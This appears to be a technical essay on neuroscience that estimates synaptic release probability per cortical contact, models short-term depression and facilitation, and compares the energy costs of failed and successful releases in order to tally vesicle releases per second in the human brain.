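The evidence on whether *p* falls with age is mixed. In layer 5, Voinova and colleagues compared the responses to two spikes a tenth of a second apart. The second response was 64% as large as the first at two weeks of age, and 110% as large at four weeks. A larger second response usually means the first spike used up fewer vesicles, which would fit a lower *p* in older animals. But the initial failure rate hardly changed between those ages.

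Borst's main argument for a low *p* uses the same reasoning. In living animals, the size of a synapse's response depends fairly little on what the synapse has just done. If *p* were high, a spike would use up many of the ready vesicles and the next response would be clearly smaller. But Dürst and colleagues found that with 4 millimolar calcium and *p* at 0.87, the second response of connected hippocampal pairs was still 86% as large as the first. They suggest that calcium left over from the first spike raised the chance of release for the remaining vesicles and made up for most of the loss. A steady response is therefore only weak evidence of a low *p*, and direct measurements in living animals are stronger evidence.

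### Measurements in living animals

In *In Vivo Monosynaptic Excitatory Transmission between Layer 2 Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Jouhanneau, Kremkow and colleagues (2015) report paired recordings from the cortex of anaesthetised mice about three weeks old. They tested 878 possible connections between neighbouring pyramidal cells and found 59 actual connections. The mean failure rate was 22%. They describe failures in earlier slice work as extremely rare, so their result supports Borst's claim that release is less reliable in the living brain.

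The 22% failure rate is for whole connections, which can have several contacts, so it doesn't show that *p* is 0.78 for each contact. Yang and colleagues cite an average of four contacts for connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3. If the layer 2 connections also had four, *p* would be 0.32. Three contacts would give 0.40 and five would give 0.26.

These figures may be too high or too low. Jouhanneau and colleagues found a smaller share of connected pairs than an earlier slice study of the same cells, and they suggest that they may have missed unreliable connections. If so, the 59 connections they measured were more reliable than average, and the figures are too high. But three-quarters of those connections had mean responses below half a millivolt, so the team may have mistaken some small responses for failures, which would make the figures too low. The team also analysed only the quiet phases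 that alternate with busy ones under this anaesthetic, so the results may not hold for an awake, active cortex.

Glutamate imaging in living cortex gives a higher figure, though from only six terminals. Aggarwal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Glutamate indicators with improved activation kinetics and localization for imaging synaptic transmission*, tested a new version of the sensor in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised mice. They recorded a neuron's spikes with an electrode while imaging its terminals 500 times per second. With a detection threshold that caught 70% of spikes, they had only 0.2 false alarms per second, and they attributed most of the missed spikes to failed releases. That suggests a *p* of roughly 0.7. But the purpose was to compare the new sensor with an older one, at thresholds where each caught 70% of spikes, rather than to survey release probability, and terminals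 that give a clear signal are the natural ones to choose for such a test.

A newer pair of sensors could support a proper survey. In *Glutamate indicators with increased sensitivity and tailored deactivation rates*, Aggarwal, Negrean and colleagues (2025) report that the sensors can detect single vesicles in living mice. They measured the size and speed of the flashes at 21 terminals with the faster sensor and 17 with the slower one. Using the same set-up on a random sample of terminals in awake animals would give *p* per contact without the conversions and corrections that every other method needs.

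### How much synapses differ

Release probability varied widely among the terminals that Dürst and colleagues measured. At 1 millimolar calcium, the mean was 0.26 and the standard deviation was about 0.16, or 61% of the mean. At 2 millimolar, individual terminals ranged from 0.17 to 0.99.

Some of the spread seems to arise because release probability is lower at connections with more release sites. BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, quotes a 2012 review by Harris, Jolivet and Attwell of results from cortex and hippocampus. The mean release probability was about 0.7 at connections with one release site, 0.25 to 0.4 with four sites, and 0.1 with about ten.

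If the sites release independently, the whole connection then fails on 30% of spikes with one site, 13% to 32% with four, and 35% with ten. Release probability per site falls sevenfold, from 0.7 with one site to 0.1 with ten, while the reliability of the connection hardly changes. Knowing that a connection fails on about 30% of spikes is therefore not enough to determine the release probability at each site.

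Part of this pattern may be a statistical artifact. A recording gives a fairly accurate estimate of the average response, which is the product of *n*, *p* and *q*, but separating the three is much harder. Dürst and colleagues found that different combinations of *n* and *p* fitted their data almost equally well. An analysis that overestimates *n* will tend to underestimate *p*, so such errors would make *p* appear to fall as *n* rises even if the true values were unrelated. In the figures from Harris and colleagues, *n* × *p* stays between 0.7 and 1.6 while *n* rises tenfold, which is roughly what such errors would produce. They may not explain the whole pattern, but the figure of 0.1 for ten sites is less reliable than the general downward trend.

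If the pattern is real, it affects which average a tally should use. Suppose there are equal numbers of connections with one, four and ten contacts, each contact has one site, and *p* is 0.7, 0.325 and 0.1 respectively. The average *p* is 0.38 over connections but 0.20 over contacts, because two-thirds of the contacts belong to the ten-contact connections. A tally that multiplies by the number of contacts should use the lower figure.

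### Applying a connection's failure rate to contacts

The most common mistake with these data is to treat a connection's failure rate as the failure rate of each contact. Suppose a connection has five contacts, each with release probability *p* = 0.25. All five fail together on 24% of spikes (0.75⁵), so a paired recording shows a response to the other 76%. Someone who reads "24% failures" in a paper and applies it to 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second at contacts would estimate 7.6 × 10¹³ releases per second. The correct figure is 2.5 × 10¹³, about a third as many. The 76% applies only to spike arrivals counted per connection, and there are a fifth as many of those.

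*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003), which adapts an energy budget for rat cortex to the human brain, cites neocortical failure rates below 20%. These are very probably rates per connection. If they were rates per contact, *p* would be above 0.8, about three times the value that Dürst and colleagues measured at near-natural calcium. Rates below 20% are ordinary for whole connections; the medians of Voinova and colleagues were all 6% or less. Using Lennie's figure in a count of contacts therefore requires converting it to a release probability per contact. For example, a 20% failure rate over five contacts implies *p* = 0.28.

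The conversion gives the wrong answer when applied to a failure rate averaged across connections. Take two connections with four contacts each, one with *p* = 0.1 at every contact and the other with *p* = 0.6. They fail on 66% and 3% of spikes, or 34% on average. Converting the 34% gives *p* = 0.24, although the true average is 0.35. It is better to convert each connection's failure rate separately and then average the results. The estimate of 0.26 to 0.40 from the living mouse cortex comes from a mean failure rate, so it is probably too low for this reason. Differences between the contacts *within* a connection instead make the converted value too high.

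### Human synapses

The *p* of 0.92 derived from Molnár and colleagues' human recordings applies to contacts onto fast-spiking interneurons. But pyramidal cells make most of their contacts on other pyramidal cells, and a terminal's reliability can depend on the type of cell it contacts. If a tenth of human contacts had *p* = 0.92 and the rest had 0.3, the average would be only 0.36, because it depends mostly on the more common contacts.

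Differences in calcium concentration can also distort comparisons between species. *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit of the adult mouse* used 1.3 millimolar calcium for many of its human recordings and 2 millimolar for its mouse recordings. By the curve from Voinova and colleagues, that difference alone would make human connections look about a quarter weaker. Human slices also come from patients who needed brain surgery, and researchers can't make the same paired recordings in healthy people to check whether the slice values hold.

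### A range for cortical contacts

The measurements look more consistent when converted to the same unit. The table gives the main ones as *p* per contact, with the assumptions behind each conversion.

| Source | Tissue | Measurement | *p* per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dürst and colleagues | Rat hippocampus, cultured slices, 1 millimolar calcium | Releases at 27 single terminals | 0.26 |
| Molnár and colleagues | Rat cortex, slices | 0.17 per site | 0.26 with 1.6 sites per contact |
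| Jouhanneau and colleagues | Mouse cortex, living animals | 22% failures per connection | 0.26 to 0.40 with five to three contacts |
| Shin and colleagues | Rat prefrontal cortex, slices | 0.32 per site | 0.54 if a contact has two sites |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex, living animals | 70% of spikes detected at six terminals | Roughly 0.7 |
| Molnár and colleagues | Human cortex, slices | 0.33 per site | 0.92 with 6.2 sites per contact |

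A release probability (*p*) of 0.2 to 0.5 per spike is defensible for excitatory contacts in the cortex, with 0.3 as a working value. There would then be two to five spike arrivals for each release. In *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020) give a wider range of 0.2 to 0.8 for synapses in the central nervous system and say that experiments in living animals suggest values near the low end. The upper limit of 0.5 also fits a simulation by Yang and colleagues of connections with about four contacts each. Complete failures became rare in the simulation as *p* approached 0.5 and were often absent above it, whereas real recordings contain failures.

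The lower limit is less secure than the upper one. Several of the methods tend to miss contacts that seldom release, and if there are many of these, the true average could be below 0.2. The working value also depends heavily on 27 terminals in cultured hippocampus and on a contact count that Jouhanneau and colleagues did not measure. Almost all of the evidence comes from young rodents and from synapses that release glutamate. It provides little information about inhibitory contacts and none about the cerebellum, which a whole-brain tally has to include. The upper limit is also in doubt for human cortex, because the one human value in the table is far above it. Only measurements of connections between human pyramidal cells could show whether that value is typical.

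## Averaging release over the spikes neurons actually fire

The working value of 0.3 mostly describes rested contacts. Counting releases requires an average over spike arrivals, and many spikes arrive before the contact has recovered from the previous one. Busy contacts also receive more spikes than quiet ones, so their release probability should weigh more in the average. The *spike-weighted release probability*, which is the number of arrivals that cause a release divided by the total number of arrivals, accounts for both effects.

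### How one spike changes the next release

Short-term plasticity comes from leftover calcium and from empty release sites. The review *Biophysical properties of presynaptic short-term plasticity in hippocampal neurons* (Dutta Roy, Stefan and Rosenmund, 2014) cites measurements from cortical pyramidal cells in which a spike raised calcium from about 100 to 600 nanomolar, and the extra calcium took about a tenth of a second to decay. Another spike within that time is more likely to make a ready vesicle fuse, which is called facilitation. An empty site can take hundreds of milliseconds or longer to refill, and the resulting drop in release is called depression.

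Depression and facilitation both occur at the same contact, and the resting *p* largely determines which is stronger. Depression tends to be stronger when *p* is high, since the chance of fusion also has little room to rise, and facilitation tends to be stronger when *p* is low.

Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram (1998), in *Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, describe the two processes with two variables. For a contact with a single release site, *x* can stand for the chance that the site holds a ready vesicle and *u* for the chance that a ready vesicle fuses. When a spike arrives, three things happen in order:

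*u* rises to *u* + *U*(1 − *u*)

the contact releases with probability *u* × *x*

*x* falls to *x* − *u* × *x*

Between spikes, *u* decays towards 0 and *x* recovers towards 1:

d*u*/d*t* = −*u*/*F*

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)/*D*

A rested contact has *u* = 0 and *x* = 1, so it releases on the first spike with probability *U*. *F* is the time constant of facilitation, and *D* is the time constant of recovery from depression.

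Barros-Zulaica and colleagues fitted these equations to their 33 pairs of layer 5 pyramidal cells and got average values of *U* = 0.38, *D* = 366 milliseconds and *F* = 26 milliseconds. With those values, five spikes 50 milliseconds apart give:

| Spike | *u* | *x* | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
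| 5 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The five spikes cause 1.14 releases on average, or 0.23 per spike. Multiplying the resting value by five would give 1.9. Facilitation has little effect here because *F* is so short that most of the increase in *u* decays within 50 milliseconds.

### Releases per spike at different firing rates

Neurons fire irregularly. For spikes at random moments with an average rate *r*, Tauffer and Kumar (2021), in *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Makes Neurons Sensitive to the Distribution of Presynaptic Population*, give the steady state of the same model:

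*u* = *U*(1 + *Fr*) / (1 + *UFr*)

releases per spike = *u* / (1 + *uDr*)

The table below applies these formulas to the layer 5 contact and to a facilitating contact. The facilitating contact has the values that Tsodyks and colleagues used for a connection from a pyramidal cell to an inhibitory interneuron (*U* = 0.03, *D* = 130 milliseconds, *F* = 530 milliseconds).

| Spikes per second | Releases per spike, depressing contact | Releases per spike, facilitating contact |
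|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

At rest, the depressing contact is more than ten times as likely to release as the facilitating one, but at 20 spikes per second it is less likely. The facilitating contact's release probability peaks near 20 spikes per second and then declines, because even a site that rarely releases runs short of vesicles if spikes come fast enough.

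Between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, the range that Carlsmith uses, the depressing contact loses only about a tenth of its release probability. The correction is far larger for estimates that assume high firing rates. At 50 spikes per second, a constant *p* of 0.38 would give 19 releases per second, compared with 2.5 in the model, because a site cannot release faster than it refills. The model may set this limit too low because it keeps *D* fixed, whereas Dutta Roy and colleagues report that refilling speeds up as calcium accumulates during a train of spikes.

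But a low average rate does not guarantee a small correction. A neuron that fires one burst of five spikes every ten seconds averages 0.5 spikes per second. If the spikes in each burst are 50 milliseconds apart, the depressing contact releases on 23% of them, as in the worked example, compared with 36% if the same number of spikes came at random moments.

Total release also depends on how spikes are distributed among neurons, even if all their contacts are identical. Suppose ten neurons each fire once per second and each makes one depressing contact. Together, these contacts release 3.4 times per second. If one neuron fires ten times per second and the other nine are silent, the total falls to 1.7. With facilitating contacts, concentrating the spikes in one neuron instead raises the total from 0.45 to 1.3 releases per second. Tauffer and Kumar argue that a receiving cell could use this difference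 to distinguish a signal carried by a few neurons from a general rise in background activity.

### The Maass–Zador rule

The Tsodyks–Markram equations follow averages, so every spike lowers *x* a little, whether or not a vesicle fused. Maass and Zador (1999), in *Dynamic Stochastic Synapses as Computational Units*, model individual releases and failures at a single site. The chance that a spike causes a release is

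*p* = 1 − exp(−*C* × *V*)

*C* stands for facilitation and *V* for the supply of available vesicles. If *s* is the time since an earlier event, then

*C* = *C*₀ + the sum of *α* exp(−*s*/*τ*C) over all earlier spikes

*V* = *V*₀ − the sum of exp(−*s*/*τ*V) over earlier releases only, but never below 0

Here *C*₀ and *V*₀ are the resting values, *α* is the facilitation each spike adds, and *τ*C and *τ*V set how quickly the effects fade. One way to understand the exponential is to treat *C* × *V* as the average number of vesicles that would fuse if each fused independently. The chance that none fuses is then exp(−*C* × *V*). When *C* × *V* is small, *p* is close to *C* × *V*, which has the same form as *u* × *x*.

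Maass and Zador illustrate the rule with *C*₀ = 1.5, *V*₀ = 0.5, *α* = 0.7, *τ*C = 5 and *τ*V = 9, in arbitrary units of time. The first spike causes a release with probability 0.53. Suppose another arrives two units later. If the first spike failed, *V* is still 0.5 and *C* has risen to 1.97, so *p* is 0.63. If the first spike caused a release, *V* is 0 and the contact cannot release again yet. Over many trials, the second spike causes a release 30% of the time, which is the average of 63% after a failure and zero after a release, weighted by how often each occurs.

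The rule also limits how far a contact can depress between two spikes. A failure uses up nothing, so it leaves *p* at least as high as before. If *p*₁ is the chance of release on the first spike, a failure happens with probability 1 − *p*₁, so the chance of release on the second spike must exceed *p*₁(1 − *p*₁), as Maass and Zador prove. This lower bound is 0.21 for a contact that starts at 0.3 and 0.16 for one that starts at 0.8. Severe depression is therefore mainly a problem for estimates that start from a high resting value.

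### Depression and facilitation in working tissue

The layer 5 values above come from slices of young rat cortex in 2 millimolar calcium, which raises both the resting *p* and depression. *Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity in an Active Cortical Network* compares such conditions with slices that had 1 to 1.2 millimolar calcium and ongoing activity. In the active slices, responses tended to grow over 10 to 15 spikes and depressed only in longer trains, whereas in silent slices with 2 millimolar calcium they depressed early.

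Synapses in living mice also behave differently depending on the type of cell receiving the signal. *In Vivo Measurement of Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Connectivity and Synaptic Transmission* reports strong facilitation at synapses onto interneurons containing somatostatin. Responses in interneurons containing parvalbumin were reliable and changed little during a train of spikes, although earlier slice studies typically found strong depression at these synapses.

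Klyachko and Stevens (2006), in *Excitatory and Feed-Forward Inhibitory Hippocampal Synapses Work Synergistically as an Adaptive Filter*, tested hippocampal slices with spike trains recorded from freely moving rodents. The trains came from place cells, which fire rapidly when the animal enters a particular location and are nearly silent elsewhere. Their bursts averaged about 13 spikes at 29 per second. At 33 to 34 °C, excitatory responses grew to 2.1 times their resting size during bursts, while inhibitory responses fell to 0.73 times theirs. Between bursts, excitatory responses were close to resting size.

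If these changes came entirely from the terminals, an excitatory contact with a resting *p* of 0.2 would release on about 40% of the spikes in a burst. Most of a place cell's spikes may come in bursts, so its spike-weighted *p* could be nearly twice the resting value. A contact with a resting *p* above 0.5 could not double its chance of release, though it could release more vesicles each time. Hippocampal mossy fibres, another set of excitatory axons, facilitate even more, and *Natural Spike Trains Trigger Short- and Long-Lasting Dynamics* reports increases of up to 500% with natural firing patterns.

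It is therefore unclear whether bursts raise or lower the average release probability in cortical pyramidal cells at natural calcium levels. In the layer 5 example, *p* fell to 60% of its resting value, while in the hippocampal bursts it doubled. With a working value of 0.3, those changes would give averages of about 0.18 and 0.6, but only for neurons that fire nearly all their spikes in such bursts.

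### Weighting each contact by its spikes

Release probability (*p*) also differs between contacts for reasons unrelated to their recent spikes. The release count is the sum over contacts of each one's firing rate times its own *p*, and using the average rate times the average *p* instead can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose 10% of contacts receive 5 spikes per second and have *p* = 0.2, while the other 90% receive 0.1 spikes per second and have *p* = 0.5. The average number of releases per contact per second is

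0.1 × 5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.145

The average rate is 0.59 spikes per second and the average *p* over contacts is 0.47. Multiplying these averages gives 0.277 releases per second, almost twice the true figure of 0.145. The spike-weighted *p* is 0.145/0.59, or 0.25. This is close to the busy contacts' *p* of 0.2 because they receive 85% of the spikes, though they make up only a tenth of the contacts.

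If we swap the two probabilities, so that the busy contacts have *p* = 0.5, the average over contacts is too low instead of too high. It is 0.23, while the spike-weighted *p* is 0.45.

In general,

spike-weighted *p* = average *p* × (1 + *ρ* × CV of rates × CV of *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between rate and *p* across contacts, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When *ρ* is zero, the plain average is correct however much the contacts differ. The terminals that Dürst and colleagues imaged had a CV of 0.61 for *p*. If firing rates had a CV of 1.5, a correlation of −0.3 would lower an average *p* of 0.3 to 0.22, and a correlation of +0.3 would raise it to 0.38. A modest correlation can thus shift the release count by about a quarter.

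### Are busy contacts less likely to release?

Firing rates vary enough for this to matter. *Transgenic Mouse Models Enabling Photolabeling of Individual Neurons In Vivo* describes a mouse auditory cortex in which most cells fire slowly and a small fraction fire at high rates. Activity levels measured 90 minutes apart were highly correlated, so these differences last at least that long.

There seems to be no direct evidence on the correlation with *p* in cortex. Getting it would require recording a neuron's natural firing and the releases at its terminals in the same awake animal, for a representative sample of neurons.

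Some indirect evidence suggests that busy contacts have a lower *p*. The best comes from the calyx of Held, a giant terminal in the auditory brainstem. *High Entrainment Constrains Synaptic Depression Levels* cites recordings from living animals in which calyces on neurons firing below 20 spikes per second depressed by 23%, and those on faster-firing neurons by 8%. A likely explanation is that constant firing keeps the busy terminals partly depleted, so further spikes reduce their release by less. But cortical neurons fire far more slowly on average, so their contacts have more time to refill.

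Slower adjustments could have a similar effect. *Rapid homeostatic plasticity and neuropsychiatric therapeutics* reviews evidence that terminals can change their release probability to counteract a lasting change in network activity. If each contact adjusted separately, those that persistently receive many spikes would tend to have a lower *p*. Facilitation works against this by raising *p* at the contacts receiving the most spikes at the moment.

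Cell type might create a correlation between firing rate and *p*, in either direction. *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024* describes recordings from human layers 2 and 3, where many connections were weak and facilitating and a few were strong and depressing. Connections within one subtype of pyramidal cell were among the strongest and most depressing, while those within another were weaker and facilitating. If the subtypes also fire at different rates, rate and *p* are correlated.

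Differences between receiving cells matter less, because all contacts on one axon receive the same spikes. If contacts on somatostatin cells have a low *p* and those on parvalbumin cells a high one, *p* varies more, but this doesn't link it to firing rate. These differences produce a correlation only if fast-firing neurons contact different targets from slow ones. Until someone measures *ρ*, it is sensible to assume it is zero and test how much the total changes with a moderate correlation of either sign.

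### Several vesicles from one spike

If a contact has two independent sites, each with a release probability of 0.25, at least one site releases on 44% of arriving spikes (1 − 0.75²), but the average number of vesicles released is 0.5 per spike. Using 0.5 as the chance of success would overstate the number of spikes that trigger release by 14%.

There is good evidence that many cortical contacts can release several vesicles at once. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* combined recordings from connected pyramidal cells in mouse cortex with electron microscopy of the contacts between them, and found at least 2.7 release sites per contact on average. *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics* sets *n* to the number of contacts, but also concludes that a single active zone releases several vesicles per spike. Barros-Zulaica and colleagues extended their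 method to five other types of cortical connection, and estimated about two to three releasable vesicles per contact for four types and 1.3 for the fifth.

The exceptions seem to depend on the connection, the area and the species. A review, *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings*, lists connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3 in the rat as releasing one vesicle at a time. In mice, connections between excitatory layer 4 cells release one vesicle at a time in the visual cortex but several in the somatosensory cortex.

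In the human connections onto interneurons, Molnár and colleagues used electron microscopy and found an average of 4.2 docked vesicles per active zone, compared with 1.3 in the rat. This supports their much higher estimate of release sites in human tissue. But the earlier figure of two vesicles per arrival applies at 1.5 millimolar calcium. At 1 millimolar, the average human response was only 40% as large. If the whole drop came from release probability, *p* per site would be about 0.13. An arrival would then release 0.8 vesicles on average, and 42% of arrivals would release none.

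*The Small and Dynamic Pre-primed Pool at the Release Site* proposes instead that docked vesicles form small groups, and that each group releases at most one vesicle per spike because a release briefly prevents the others in the group from fusing. A contact with several groups could still release several vesicles. But if the two sites in the example belonged to one group, the contact would release 0.44 vesicles per arrival, and the two counts would agree.

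For a typical cortical contact, these pictures give similar totals. If *p* is 0.3 and the contact has 2.7 equal and independent sites, the vesicle count is 11% higher than the release count. Even with unlimited sites, it would be only 19% higher. The gap becomes large only where *p* is high, as in the human connections at 1.5 millimolar calcium.

### Spontaneous and delayed release

Spontaneous release matters only for the amount of transmitter used, and it probably adds little to that. At 0.5 spikes per second and *p* = 0.3, a contact has 0.15 spike-driven releases per second. If an electrode in a cell with 10,000 contacts records ten spontaneous events per second, each contact averages 0.001 per second, less than 1% of the spike-driven rate. Adding 10% would take 150 spontaneous events per second across the cell. Electrodes miss some distant events, so the true share could be several times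 the recorded one, but it would still be minor. Spontaneous release would matter more at nearly silent contacts, where spikes cause few releases.

Spontaneous releases also rarely block the releases that spikes trigger. In the model used in *Astrocytes Optimize the Synaptic Transmission of Information*, spikes cannot release a vesicle for about 6 milliseconds after each spontaneous release. At 0.001 spontaneous releases per second, this would affect about six spike arrivals in a million.

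Delayed release is harder to dismiss, because a spike causes it. Most spike-driven releases come within a few milliseconds, but some come tens of milliseconds later. *Multiscale modeling of presynaptic dynamics from molecular to mesoscale* (Garcia, Bartol and Sejnowski, 2022) models the two kinds with separate calcium sensors. The fast sensor needs five calcium ions to trigger fusion, while the slow one needs only two and holds on to them for longer. Low levels of leftover calcium can therefore still cause a release after the fast sensor has stopped responding. This should make delayed release more common in bursts, when calcium builds up, than after isolated spikes.

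A delayed release changes only the vesicle count if the spike has already caused a prompt release. Otherwise, it turns a failure into a success, and an experimenter who looks only at the first few milliseconds will miss it. If the probability of prompt release, *p*, is 0.3 and a delayed release follows one failure in twenty, the true probability of release per spike is 0.335. There are no reliable figures for how often this happens in living cortex, but the share would have to be several times larger than one in twenty to matter as much as the uncertainty in *p*.

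## What a failed release costs the brain

A spike that releases nothing still uses energy. The axon has to carry it to the contact, and calcium usually enters the terminal whether or not a vesicle fuses. A failure saves only the energy that a release would have used, mainly for the current through the receiving cell's receptors. Separating these energy uses shows how much energy a failure takes relative to a success. It also matters for the tally, because some estimates of the brain's firing rate are derived from its energy supply and already include an assumption about *p*.

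### Costs per arrival and per release

Cells get energy from ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it splits. Ion pumps use most of the energy that neurons need for signalling. Sodium enters the cell during a spike or a synaptic current, and the pumps use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they push back out.

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) used this rate to estimate the energy needed for each step of signalling in rodent cortex. Sending one spike along about 4 centimetres of thin axon and charging the cell body and dendrites takes 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP molecules. Each released vesicle takes another 164,000. About 140,000 of these go to the receiving cell's response, almost all of them to pump out ions. Recycling the glutamate takes 11,000 and removing calcium from the terminal takes 12,000, while fusing the vesicle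 and retrieving its membrane take less than 1,000.

Lennie scaled these figures up to human cortex. Dividing the density of synapses by the density of neurons gave him 17,500 contacts per neuron. He assumed that half of all arrivals fail, and that human axons and dendrites are 2.5 times as long as a rodent's. His costs for one spike are:

| Process | ATP per spike |
|---|---|
| Carrying the spike | 9.2 × 10⁸ |
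| Receptor currents | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| Release and recycling, including calcium | 2.1 × 10⁸ |

The cost of carrying the spike is the same however many contacts fail. Spread over 17,500 contacts, it comes to about 53,000 ATP per arrival. The other two costs arise only at the 8,750 contacts that release, and come to about 161,000 ATP for each. So

average ATP per arrival = 53,000 + *p* × 161,000

A failed release uses 53,000 ATP molecules, about a quarter of the 214,000 that a successful release uses. At the working release probability of *p* = 0.3, failures would use 37% of the energy that spikes consume.

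The 53,000 ATP is each contact's share of the energy a neuron uses to fire a spike. With 100 millimetres of axon in the grey matter, a neuron has one contact about every 6 micrometres, and the axon would still have to charge that stretch of membrane if the contact weren't there. About a sixth of the energy is used in the dendrites and cell body of the neuron that fired, and has little to do with the spike arriving at a contact. Without that part, a failure uses about 44,000 ATP, or a fifth of what a success uses.

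The energy used by a release is less certain. Attwell and Laughlin found that published values for the current from one vesicle in the neocortex differed more than tenfold, so they relied mostly on better measurements from other regions. If the true energy use of the receptors were half their estimate, a failure would use 37% as much energy as a success, and if it were double, 15%. Lennie also had to assume that a human synapse uses the same energy per vesicle as a rat synapse.

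### Calcium at failed releases

Lennie's budget, like the one he built on, counts the energy used to remove calcium only when a vesicle is released. The figure of 12,000 calcium ions per released vesicle comes from calyx terminals, according to BioNumbers' *Influx of Ca2+ triggerred by presynaptic action potential*, and removing each ion takes one ATP. This kind of average divides all the calcium that entered by the number of vesicles released, so it includes calcium that entered at sites that failed to release, but only at the release probability *p* of the original experiment. Lowering *p* in the budget reduces the energy for calcium removal in proportion, although calcium would still enter real terminals with every action potential.

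Evidence from fruit fly larvae supports counting calcium entry for every spike that arrives, whether or not it triggers a release. In *High probability neurotransmitter release sites represent an energy efficient design*, Lu, Chouhan and colleagues (2016) compared two motor neurons that contact the same muscle fibre, one with a release probability per site of 0.33 and the other 0.11. The researchers measured how much calcium entered each whole terminal after one spike and divided it by the number of sites. This gave about 9,800 ions per site in the more reliable terminal and 5,200 in the less reliable one. Most of the sites included in each average had failed to release transmitter.

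Dividing by vesicles instead gives about 30,000 calcium ions per release in the reliable terminal and 48,000 in the unreliable one. The amount of calcium per vesicle therefore varies, even between two terminals on one muscle fibre. The terminal with the lower release probability took in less calcium per site but more per release, because that calcium was divided among fewer releases.

The correction to Lennie's budget is modest. If every arrival lets in 12,000 calcium ions, a failure uses 65,000 ATP and a success still uses 214,000, so the ratio of failure to success rises from 25% to 30%. If we instead spread his calcium total over all arrivals, each lets in 6,000 ions and the ratio is 28%. BioNumbers' *Number of calcium ions required to release neurotransmitter vesicle at presynaptic cleft* gives a range of 200 to 13,000 ions per vesicle, and at the low end calcium would hardly change the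 ratio.

Later models have mostly kept the old convention. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) multiplies the terminal's energy use by the release probability, just as it does the receptors'. In *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, Yuan, Huo and Fang (2018) assume a fixed 164,000 ATP per vesicle because they consider calcium entry hard to estimate when spikes keep arriving. A failed release therefore uses no energy in their synapse model. Treating failures this way has little effect on the total energy, but it makes such models a poor guide to how much energy a failure uses.

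Terminals also use energy whether or not spikes arrive or vesicles are released. *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden* reports that maintaining stored vesicles takes a large amount of this energy. The energy used by a failed release is therefore what the arriving spike adds to this baseline.

### Cheaper spikes in later budgets

The estimate of a quarter depends on an old figure for the energy a spike uses. During a spike, sodium flows into the axon and potassium flows out. When the two currents overlap, they cancel, so extra sodium must enter to produce the same voltage change. Attwell and Laughlin allowed for this by multiplying the theoretical minimum of sodium by four, a factor taken from the squid giant axon.

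Mammalian neurons turned out to be more efficient. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced the factor of four with 1.24, which other researchers had measured in cortical pyramidal cells. This cut the estimated energy per spike by 69% and reduced spikes' share of signalling energy in the rodent cortex from 47% to 21%. Receptors then had the largest share, at 50%.

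Lennie scaled his figure from the old one, so the same reduction applies. Carrying the spike then takes about 16,000 ATP per arrival instead of 53,000, and a failure uses 9% as much energy as a success. Calcium now makes a bigger difference. With 12,000 calcium ions per arrival, a failure uses 28,000 ATP, or 16% as much as a success. Roughly a tenth to a sixth of the energy of a success is therefore a better estimate than a quarter, though the doubts about receptor currents still apply.

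Howarth and colleagues' energy budget for the cerebellum shows that releasing transmitter uses little energy, and that a successful release uses more mainly because the receiving cell responds. They assume that 85% of the contacts between granule cell axons and Purkinje cells are silent because they release no glutamate. If all those silent contacts worked, the cerebellar cortex would use 38% more energy. If they released glutamate onto membrane without receptors for it, energy use would rise by only 2%.

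### Firing rates worked out from energy

Electrodes tend to pick up active neurons and miss quiet ones, so recordings can overstate the average firing rate. An energy budget is another way to estimate this rate, because the cortex can't fire more spikes than its energy supply supports.

Lennie starts from the glucose that human cortex consumes, which yields 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, runs the pumps that exchange sodium for potassium. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of that, leaving 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes and their effects. This gives each of the 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons 3.4 × 10⁸ ATP per second. Each spike uses 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP for these pumps and a little more for calcium removal and recycling, which are counted separately. The neurons can therefore average 0.16 spikes per second, which AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates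 of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) adopts as its estimate.

The 2.2 × 10⁹ contains Lennie's assumption that half of all arrivals fail. Writing *p* back in, with 140,000 ATP of receptor costs for each release, gives

spikes per second = 3.4 × 10⁸ / (9.2 × 10⁸ + *p* × 2.45 × 10⁹)

This reproduces the rates in Lennie's supplement of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24 spikes per second for failure rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. His densities imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴ contacts in the cortex. The table multiplies this number by each rate, then repeats the calculation with Howarth and colleagues' lower estimate of the energy used per spike.

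| Failure rate | Spikes per second | Arrivals per second | Releases per second | Arrivals, cheaper spikes | Releases, cheaper spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 5.1 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹³ |
| 50% | 0.16 | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10¹³ |
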